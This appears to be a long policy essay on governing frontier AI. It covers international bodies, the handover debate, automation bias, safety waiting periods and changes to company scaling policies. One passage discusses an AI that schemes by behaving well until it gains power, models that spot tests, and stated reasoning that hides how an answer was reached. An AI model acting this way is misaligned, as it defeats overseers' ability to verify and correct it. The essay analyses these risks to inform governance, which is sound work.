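Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what they expect to gain by racing. Suppose a government values a joint slowdown at 6, winning the race at 10, and a disaster along the way at −90. If the chance of disaster is r, racing against a rival that slows down is worth 10 − 100r, which is more than 6 whenever r is below 4%. A government that puts the risk at 1% would therefore race even against a rival it trusted completely, while one that puts it at 10% would slow down if it were assured that its rival would too. These governments would need quite different treaties even if they disagreed only about the danger. Convincing evidence that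 racing is dangerous could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so evaluators may help diplomacy even if they take no part in negotiations.

Anthropic is willing to slow down if the rest of the industry does, as one would expect in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. The proposed global citizens' assembly relies on countries being willing to do the same. President Trump's public position is less promising, because threatening to prosecute companies for slowing down penalizes cooperation.

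How much power to centralise depends partly on whether AI competition is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the others will, so they need inspectors whom all sides believe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting even if the others cooperate, so somebody has to be able to punish the strongest participant. A body that could punish the United States or China would itself be dangerous. It would be sensible to try inspection first, since an enforcement system would also need inspectors before anything else.

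### Who could block whom?

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers used them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find such projects. The proposal doesn't set out which countries would control the authority or how they would vote.

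The real IAEA has much less power. It inspects nuclear sites and can report to the Security Council a country that breaks its obligations, but any permanent member can veto a response. In 1993 the agency reported North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency discovered the violation but could not stop it. The treaty also lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with similar exceptions for the United States and China would exempt nearly all the frontier developers.

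China has created an organisation with a different purpose, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. At a conference the next day, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

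The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a council of member states that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these functions involves inspecting a laboratory or blocking a release.

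WAICO may still matter because its members may adopt Chinese standards along with cheap Chinese models and training. By SESEC's account, the first 37 members cover nearly half the world's land and population, and most have limited AI technology of their own. But the organisation has no power over American developers, and Chinese developers answer to their own government. Guterres wants every nation to have a seat at the table, but joining WAICO doesn't give a country a say in decisions about frontier models.

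Britain's plan would at least bring together the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, a group of large economies, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement doesn't propose giving anyone the power to block a model.

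The G20 works by consensus, so any member can hold up an agreement. It has 21 members, including the European Union and the African Union. If each were independently 95% likely to accept a good text, there would be only a 34% chance that all of them would. Negotiators avoid deadlock by weakening the text until every member accepts it. Members can also go ahead without one that objects, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025, when they adopted a declaration despite an American boycott. But a compact without the United States would leave out the country with the most advanced laboratories. American agreement looks unlikely, since Newsday reported that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against even the UN's scientific panel.

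Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't require. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law would apply to at least one frontier developer, and it would give other governments something to copy.

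| Design | Whom it could block | Who could block or escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority in OpenAI's 2023 proposal | Any developer above the threshold in a country that accepts its authority | Any country that refuses to join |
| IAEA as it exists | Nobody directly; it reports violations to the Security Council | Any permanent member of the Council can veto a response |
| Coalition described by Forethought | The member governments could block their shared project | Countries outside it, by threats; members, depending on their votes |
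| WAICO | Nobody, judging by its published functions | Non-members can ignore it |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody directly; governments would have to use their own laws | Any G20 member can withhold agreement |

Since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, an agreement between those two governments could do more to slow AI than a declaration by everyone else. Each could stop its own companies and hold the other to the deal by threatening to resume development if inspectors found cheating. That would work only if both preferred a shared slowdown to winning. The other six and a half billion people would have no vote on how much risk the two governments accepted, though their governments could press for a vote through WAICO and the G20.

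## Should AI systems advise the deciders or replace them?

People would run all of these bodies, and they would be as short of time and knowledge as everyone else. Many of them already ask AI systems for help. Some people in the AI industry expect, or hope, that the systems will eventually make the decisions too.

AI could take part in government decisions in three ways:

- Advice: the system analyses the options and a person decides.
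- Revocable delegation: the system makes some decisions itself, but people can overrule it or take the power back.
- Handover: the system gets final authority over important decisions that people now make.

An AI system that advises can end up making the decisions without anybody choosing that. A minister who has followed an AI's recommendations 500 times in a row without reading the analysis has delegated the decision, even if the rules still call the AI an adviser. A legal right to take the power back is of little use once nobody remembers how to do the work.

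### How good is the advice?

Forecasting is the easiest part of the job to score. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of forecasts by language models and people. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. A ministry may therefore soon get very good short-term forecasts in minutes. But in 2022 superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, so a model that matches them may still forecast poorly on the questions about AI that matter most here.

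Policy analysis also involves deciding what to look for and what to leave out, and those choices are harder to score than a forecast. A minister may read only the first page of a report, so an adviser that chooses the wrong finding for that page can mislead the minister even if every fact in the report is correct.

Asking the AI to grade its own reports wouldn't solve this, because language models tend to favour their own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people judged equally good.

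AI may be more useful for helping people understand each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model write statements that small groups in Britain could agree on. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. A citizens' assembly could use such help without giving up any decisions, provided its members could reject the model's drafts.

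### When people stop checking

An adviser that is usually right can still lead people to bad decisions if they rely on it too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with only gauges and others with gauges and a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, its users noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

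Expertise only partly protects people from bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists got 80% of cases right when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

People sometimes trust computers too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. So telling officials to be more sceptical won't necessarily help, because they need to be sceptical at the right moments.

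Combining human and AI judgment well is hard. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve the result when the people were better to begin with and worsen it when the AI was.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and an official is right on 80%, independently. They will disagree on 23% of the questions, and the AI will be right in 83% of those disagreements. If the official always insists on their own view, accuracy falls to 80%, whereas always deferring to the AI keeps it at 95%, which the AI would achieve without the official.

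### The argument for handover

Some people conclude that AI should replace the official. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes their reasoning. They think that if AI has proved better than people at, say, curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if the statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

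Human incompetence is a good initial reason to replace the deciders with AI systems, which wouldn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. Legislators who have never used AI may vote on how to regulate it, and forecasters do worse than simple rules. OpenAI's managers reportedly ignored a warning from their own staff.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover in October in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh lists the five versions he discusses as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest quite different amounts of power, since political philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander leans towards the God version. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied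 that it was fully aligned (that it had the aims they would want it to have), he would rather let it choose humanity's direction, and he suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Much of Alexander's claim depends on its "if." The argument from human incompetence assumes that AI would decide better than people, that people could verify its aims, and that good service is all a government owes them.

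### Would AI decide better?

AI systems will probably make many narrow decisions better than people do, if they don't already. The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive because regulators can count crashes over millions of journeys, and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. An AI that sets drug doses or schedules power stations can build up a similar record.

Few decisions about powerful AI are ever clearly shown to be right or wrong, and people disagree about what would count as success. An AI might estimate the chance of an accident better than any human expert and still have no special insight into how large a chance people should accept.

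Putting one system in charge would also remove the variety that makes human mistakes partly cancel out. 500 officials who each decide 20 cases will make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in one model that decides all 10,000 could affect every similar case at once. Using several models helps less than it might seem to, because even models from different companies share many of their errors.

### Could anyone verify its aims?

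People often judge advisers more capable than themselves. Most patients couldn't perform an operation, but they can look at a surgeon's results and get a second opinion, and they know that a bad surgeon can be sued. These checks get weaker when an AI adviser is more capable than every human expert and may anticipate them.

A system's track record is better evidence of its ability than of its aims. Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that an AI was benevolent, and nobody yet has a good answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has bad aims and is clever enough to behave well until it has real power. A thousand good decisions would leave that chance at 5%, because a schemer and a trustworthy system would produce the same record. If inspectors also had a test that a trustworthy system passes 99% of the time and a schemer 90% of the time, a pass would lower the chance only to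 about 4.6%. Evaluators increasingly find that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes a pass even less informative.

One possible way around the problem is to have AI systems check each other. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. So people can sometimes get the truth out of advisers who know more than they do. But every question had a correct answer, and the debaters could quote passages that a program checked against the story. A minister choosing between two forecasts of what an AI system will do next year has no such text to check them against. Debate also fails if both systems share a blind spot or a reason to deceive.

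How convincing an adviser sounds is a poor guide to how accurate it is. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

### Is good service enough?

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill considered an ideal version of handover, with a good despot instead of a computer. He imagined someone of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people", and asked what sort of human beings would grow up under such a ruler. He thought people who have no say in their affairs stop thinking about them, and so lose abilities they value for their own sake.

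The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could stop being kind at any time. An AI that governed well but couldn't be removed would put everybody in roughly that position. Pettit would object to people's dependence on the AI even if its good aims were permanent, unlike a human master's moods. Relying on those aims would also require having verified them.

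Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) takes a more flexible view. It holds that an authority is justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by using their own judgement. Raz exempted matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. An AI could meet this test for air traffic control but fail it for the direction of a whole society. But people will disagree about which matters should be exempt, and a parent whose child has an incurable disease might happily give up a lot of self-government for a cure. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Sam Altman has called that kind of trade "a terrible sales pitch" if it means losing all control over the future.

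Teslo's main objection is about consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. A referendum could only partly address this, because if the decision is irreversible, the voters are also deciding for people who haven't been born.

### Does Anthropic want a handover?

Mills reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees expect people to eventually hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think this would be right in many cases. The article also linked the idea to Dario Amodei, who replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of "efficiency or security".

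Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei complained that Axios's report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

His earlier remarks can be read in more than one way. In a February interview he said that people would want AI to take over decisions where lives or safety are at stake, but Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would be "ordering humans" around. Mills explains that this prediction was about research groups, where a professor now directs graduate students, but The Straits Times quotes it without that context, so it sounds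 like a forecast about government.

An old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit is more awkward, because it described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval and notes that these weren't Amodei's own words. Mowshowitz thinks the denial fits everything else Amodei has said in public.

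Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover, but this is one person's estimate, made soon after she moved to San Francisco.

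Amodei's denial and Mills's report about the staff could both be true, since a chief executive can disagree with many employees. The public evidence about Amodei himself supports him more than his critics. His distinction between tasks and government is harder to defend, because enough tasks can amount to something like government. If AI writes the software, does the research and drafts the policies, people may keep the formal right to decide without understanding what they are deciding. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

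The distinction between advising and replacing people matters most in building new AI systems. Amodei accepts that it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own, and that "we may want limits", but he hasn't said where they should be. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude accounted for over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September.

### The replies from OpenAI

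Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of handover the "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think handover is inevitable, not because they think it would be good. He thinks it is neither inevitable nor good. He argued that if believers had been told five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is.

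This is decent evidence that AI takes over from people more slowly than its builders expect, but it doesn't show where the process ends. Ball conceded that if companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, carries a note that the views aren't necessarily OpenAI's.

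OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30 and signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the statement's claim that even a "perfectly aligned" AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This directly answers Alexander, because even if people could verify an AI's aims when they switched it on, they would have no way to correct it later.

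The statement's two principles are that the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer must show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time.

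Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is fairly hard to dispute within one company, but it is less suitable for a treaty. Faisal reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, accepts that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning at length. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

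Using next-token prediction to set limits "relative to people" is also a problem because AI passed humans on this measure years ago. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people did. Somebody would therefore still have to decide which score means that a model is too far ahead.

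The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does, which seems a better test than perplexity because it measures the ability people would lose. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

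### Do the critics have a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz accepts that handing control to AI is deeply unwanted and not a good solution. But he thinks every alternative he has seen, apart from not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or would soon fall apart.

The instability comes from competition. If companies or armies that let AI decide do better than those that wait for human approval, the cautious ones have to follow or fall behind, so control can pass to AI without anyone voting for it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", observing that organisations end up "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goal was.

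Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has proposed one of the more developed alternatives. As Mowshowitz summarises it, people would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and well-behaved AI would stay far enough ahead of badly behaved AI to stop it from becoming able to endanger the world. Barak doesn't think the current path leads to this outcome. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

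Whether instability is a reason to hand over control depends on how much would be lost by waiting. Suppose a world that people govern, with all their mistakes, is worth 60 points, a world that a good AI governs is worth 100, and permanent rule by a bad one is worth 0. If now is the only chance to hand over, doing so is worthwhile once the chance that the AI is good exceeds 60%. If ten more years of research would show whether the AI is good, but waiting would lose 5 points, handing over today would make sense only if that chance exceeded about 92%. If waiting would lose 25 points, perhaps because a rival might build something dangerous in the meantime, the threshold would fall back to 60%, or lower if human control was likely to collapse anyway.

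The scores are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Mowshowitz's claim, if true, weakens the case for planning to keep control over superintelligence indefinitely. It doesn't make anyone's aims easier to verify, and it is at least as good an argument for slowing down, which reduces what everyone loses by waiting. OpenAI has promised that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control. If it keeps that promise, it in effect accepts Mowshowitz's exception.

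### Delegating without giving up control

None of this rules out letting AI make some decisions. For more than a century, legislatures have delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do, and the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo has looked for lessons about AI in administrative law, the rules that govern such agencies. Several American rules could carry over to AI. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give its reasons, and a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary".

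In 1983 the Supreme Court used that last power in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The Reagan administration's road safety agency had scrapped a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, mainly because it had come to doubt that the belts would work. The judges knew much less than the agency about car safety, but they could see that the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags, and they sent the decision back. People who couldn't produce a better analysis than an AI could question its recommendation in the same way, by asking which obvious alternatives it had considered.

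In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about fisheries regulation, the US Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. Whether or not that was right for fisheries, the principle suits AI well, because an AI system shouldn't have the last word on how far its own authority extends.

The comparison between agencies and AI systems has limits. When an agency gives false reasons, its emails may reveal the real ones, and its officials can testify under oath. An AI can write a sensible justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and researchers have found that models' stated reasoning is often incomplete. Courts also take months or years to review a decision, and an AI could make millions more in that time.

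A government could expand an AI's authority as its record improves, separately for each kind of decision. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes n decisions with no serious error, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 decisions without one. An office that handles 1,000 permits a week would reach that number in about seven months. A regulator that reviews one frontier model a month would need 2,500 years, so this method is impractical for deciding whether an AI can be trusted to approve frontier models. Even for permits, the count should restart with each new version of the AI, and a clean record is weak evidence of how a system will behave if it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

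Taking a decision back from an AI also requires people who can still make it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed, but losing a skill through lack of practice would not be surprising. A permit office could guard against this by having its staff decide a random tenth of cases without seeing the AI's answer. It could also use those cases to test fairly whether the staff or the AI made better decisions.

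## How can governance catch and correct wrong decisions?

Rules for correcting mistakes have to treat reversible mistakes differently from irreversible ones. A permit office that finds a flaw in its AI system can revoke the bad permits, but a government can't recall an AI model once people have copied its weights onto thousands of computers.

### What is waiting worth?

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when you might learn something useful before you have to make it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wild land. Flooding a valley to build a dam can't be undone, so waiting a year keeps both options open. Arrow and Fisher showed that option value is a reason to wait even for people who don't mind taking risks.

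Suppose releasing an AI model gains 10 points if it is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 5%. Releasing it now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 points. Waiting loses 1 point but lets testers catch a fraction d of harmful models before release, with no false alarms. Waiting is then worth 3.5 + 5d, so it is better than releasing now only if d is above 20%. It is worth 6 points if testers catch half of the harmful models, but only 4 if they catch a tenth.

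Now suppose the company could withdraw a harmful model after it had done only 10 points of damage. Releasing at once would be worth 9, while waiting would be worth at most 8.5, even with perfect testers. The best policy would be to release the model, watch it closely and withdraw it if it proves harmful.

False alarms make waiting less attractive. If testers also block a fraction f of safe models, waiting is worth 3.5 + 5d − 9.5f. With testers who catch 80% of harmful models and wrongly block 20% of safe ones, waiting is worth 5.6, which is still better than releasing at once. If they catch only 40% of harmful models, its value falls to 3.6, which is worse than releasing at once. A government that orders a delay without paying for good testers may therefore do more harm than good.

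Even good testers can find only the problems that show up before release. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects, and by the time they are clear, too many people depend on it for it to be changed easily. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He advised decision-makers to prefer options whose failures show up quickly and are easy to fix, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. A company follows this advice when it offers a model to a few customers through its own servers before offering it to everyone.

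### Fourteen days or ninety?

Staged release doesn't help with a model that is already building its successor. Switching the first model off won't remove any flaws it has passed on to the second. Amodei's proposed law would bar companies, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying this for 14 days and may extend the period. The article also says that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and that staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

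The waiting period probably wouldn't slow AI progress very much. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently confirm each other. Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by one year would require a wait of about 174 days.

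The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that people will lose control after six more generations of models and that all progress stops during a 14-day wait for each generation. The six waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

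These estimates measure how much time waiting provides, but its value also depends on what testers find in that time. The example above still works if "release" means letting a model improve its successor. Suppose every 60 days of waiting subtracts 1 point, and testers make most of their discoveries in the first two months.

| Wait | Cost | Harmful models caught | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 4.5 |
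| 14 days | 0.23 | 10% | 4.8 |
| 60 days | 1 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 90 days | 1.5 | 55% | 5.8 |

The detection rates are invented, but the table shows why a short wait can be worthwhile. A 14-day wait needs to catch only 5% of harmful models to justify the delay, whereas a 90-day wait needs to catch 30%.

Two weeks may be too short to catch even that many. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. The post proposes a legal minimum of 10 days of testing, possibly rising to 90. The testing period would start when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. This would prevent the developer from quietly testing one version and using another. In an emergency,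 the auditor could allow early use of a single version to deal with a specific incident.

How much a company loses by waiting depends on what its competitors do. If it waited alone and its loss tripled because customers left for rivals, the 60-day wait would be worth only 4 points to it, less than no wait. This may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and recommended at least 60 for everyone. It is also a good reason to put the longer period into law.

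Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, sets a waiting period in days but no result that the model must achieve. If the wait ends on schedule whatever the testers find, it adds delay without preventing a wrong decision. Someone needs the power to extend the wait, which the agency in Amodei's outline would have.

### Thresholds that move

A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, whereas a conditional threshold brings in stricter rules only if a model reaches a specified level of ability. Nobody has to predict when that will happen, which is useful because forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

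OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability seems to have worked as intended in 2026. The company slowed its work on Astra in August, saying it "cannot rule out" the Critical level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Acting before the evidence was conclusive gave OpenAI about three and a half more weeks to prepare safeguards. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but it isn't firmly bound by a threshold it can change as a model approaches it.

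The clearest example of such a change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, published in 2023, was the first safety framework from any company. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, compares the two versions.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic would pause development and release | No commitment to pause |
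| First threshold for automated research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Duty at that threshold | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
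| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. It also argued that it couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone.

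Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old policy already had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version widened it to apply whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

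Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest weaker policy is better than a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. They also relay Anthropic's point that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger a pause. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

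The change looks like both an honest correction and a retreat under pressure. Anthropic published its reasons, kept its existing protections and acted before reaching the highest levels. But it also dropped the promise that would have been most burdensome. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no rule required it to. That is to its credit, but outsiders can't rely on a company to take such steps once it has stopped promising to.

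The new threshold for automated research may be no easier to apply. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had a wide margin of error and used a different baseline from the one in the threshold. When the evidence is that imprecise, whether the threshold counts as met depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard puts that burden on the developer, which seems better suited to irreversible harm.

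Companies' frameworks have to change as people learn, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). A regulator could let companies tighten their rules at once but make them wait 90 days and get outside approval to loosen them. It could also apply looser rules only to models whose training hasn't begun. California's SB 53 is less demanding. It makes large developers comply with their own published frameworks but lets them change those frameworks if they publish a justification within 30 days, so they have a legal reason to promise less.

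### Expiry dates and appeals

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider rules that may have outlived their usefulness, though the review may not be thorough. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 of its surveillance powers an end date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

A useful rule can also lapse by accident. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, during a budget dispute. Congress restored it in November. If a law on frontier AI had an end date, developers who disliked it would only have to block its renewal. It would be safer to put end dates on emergency powers and permissions instead. For example, an approval to use a model for AI research could expire after six months unless the developer showed that its monitoring still worked.

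Appeals can correct individual decisions, but they mostly correct wrong refusals rather than wrong approvals. A company knows when a regulator has blocked its model and can afford lawyers to appeal, while the people endangered by a wrong approval often don't know that anyone has made a decision. If only companies can appeal, appeals will release some safe models and some dangerous ones, but they won't block any model the regulator has approved.

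One remedy is to let evaluators or a public advocate appeal against approvals. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time about safe and dangerous models alike. If a second reviewer checks every decision and a third settles any disagreement, the error rate falls to 10.4% for both, provided the reviewers' errors are independent. The extra reviews take time, so it makes sense to hold a potentially irreversible release during the appeal and let a reversible one go ahead.

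### Finding out what went wrong

None of these devices can correct a mistake that nobody has noticed. Aviation has a good system for finding mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA cannot punish them, which makes it easier for them to be honest.

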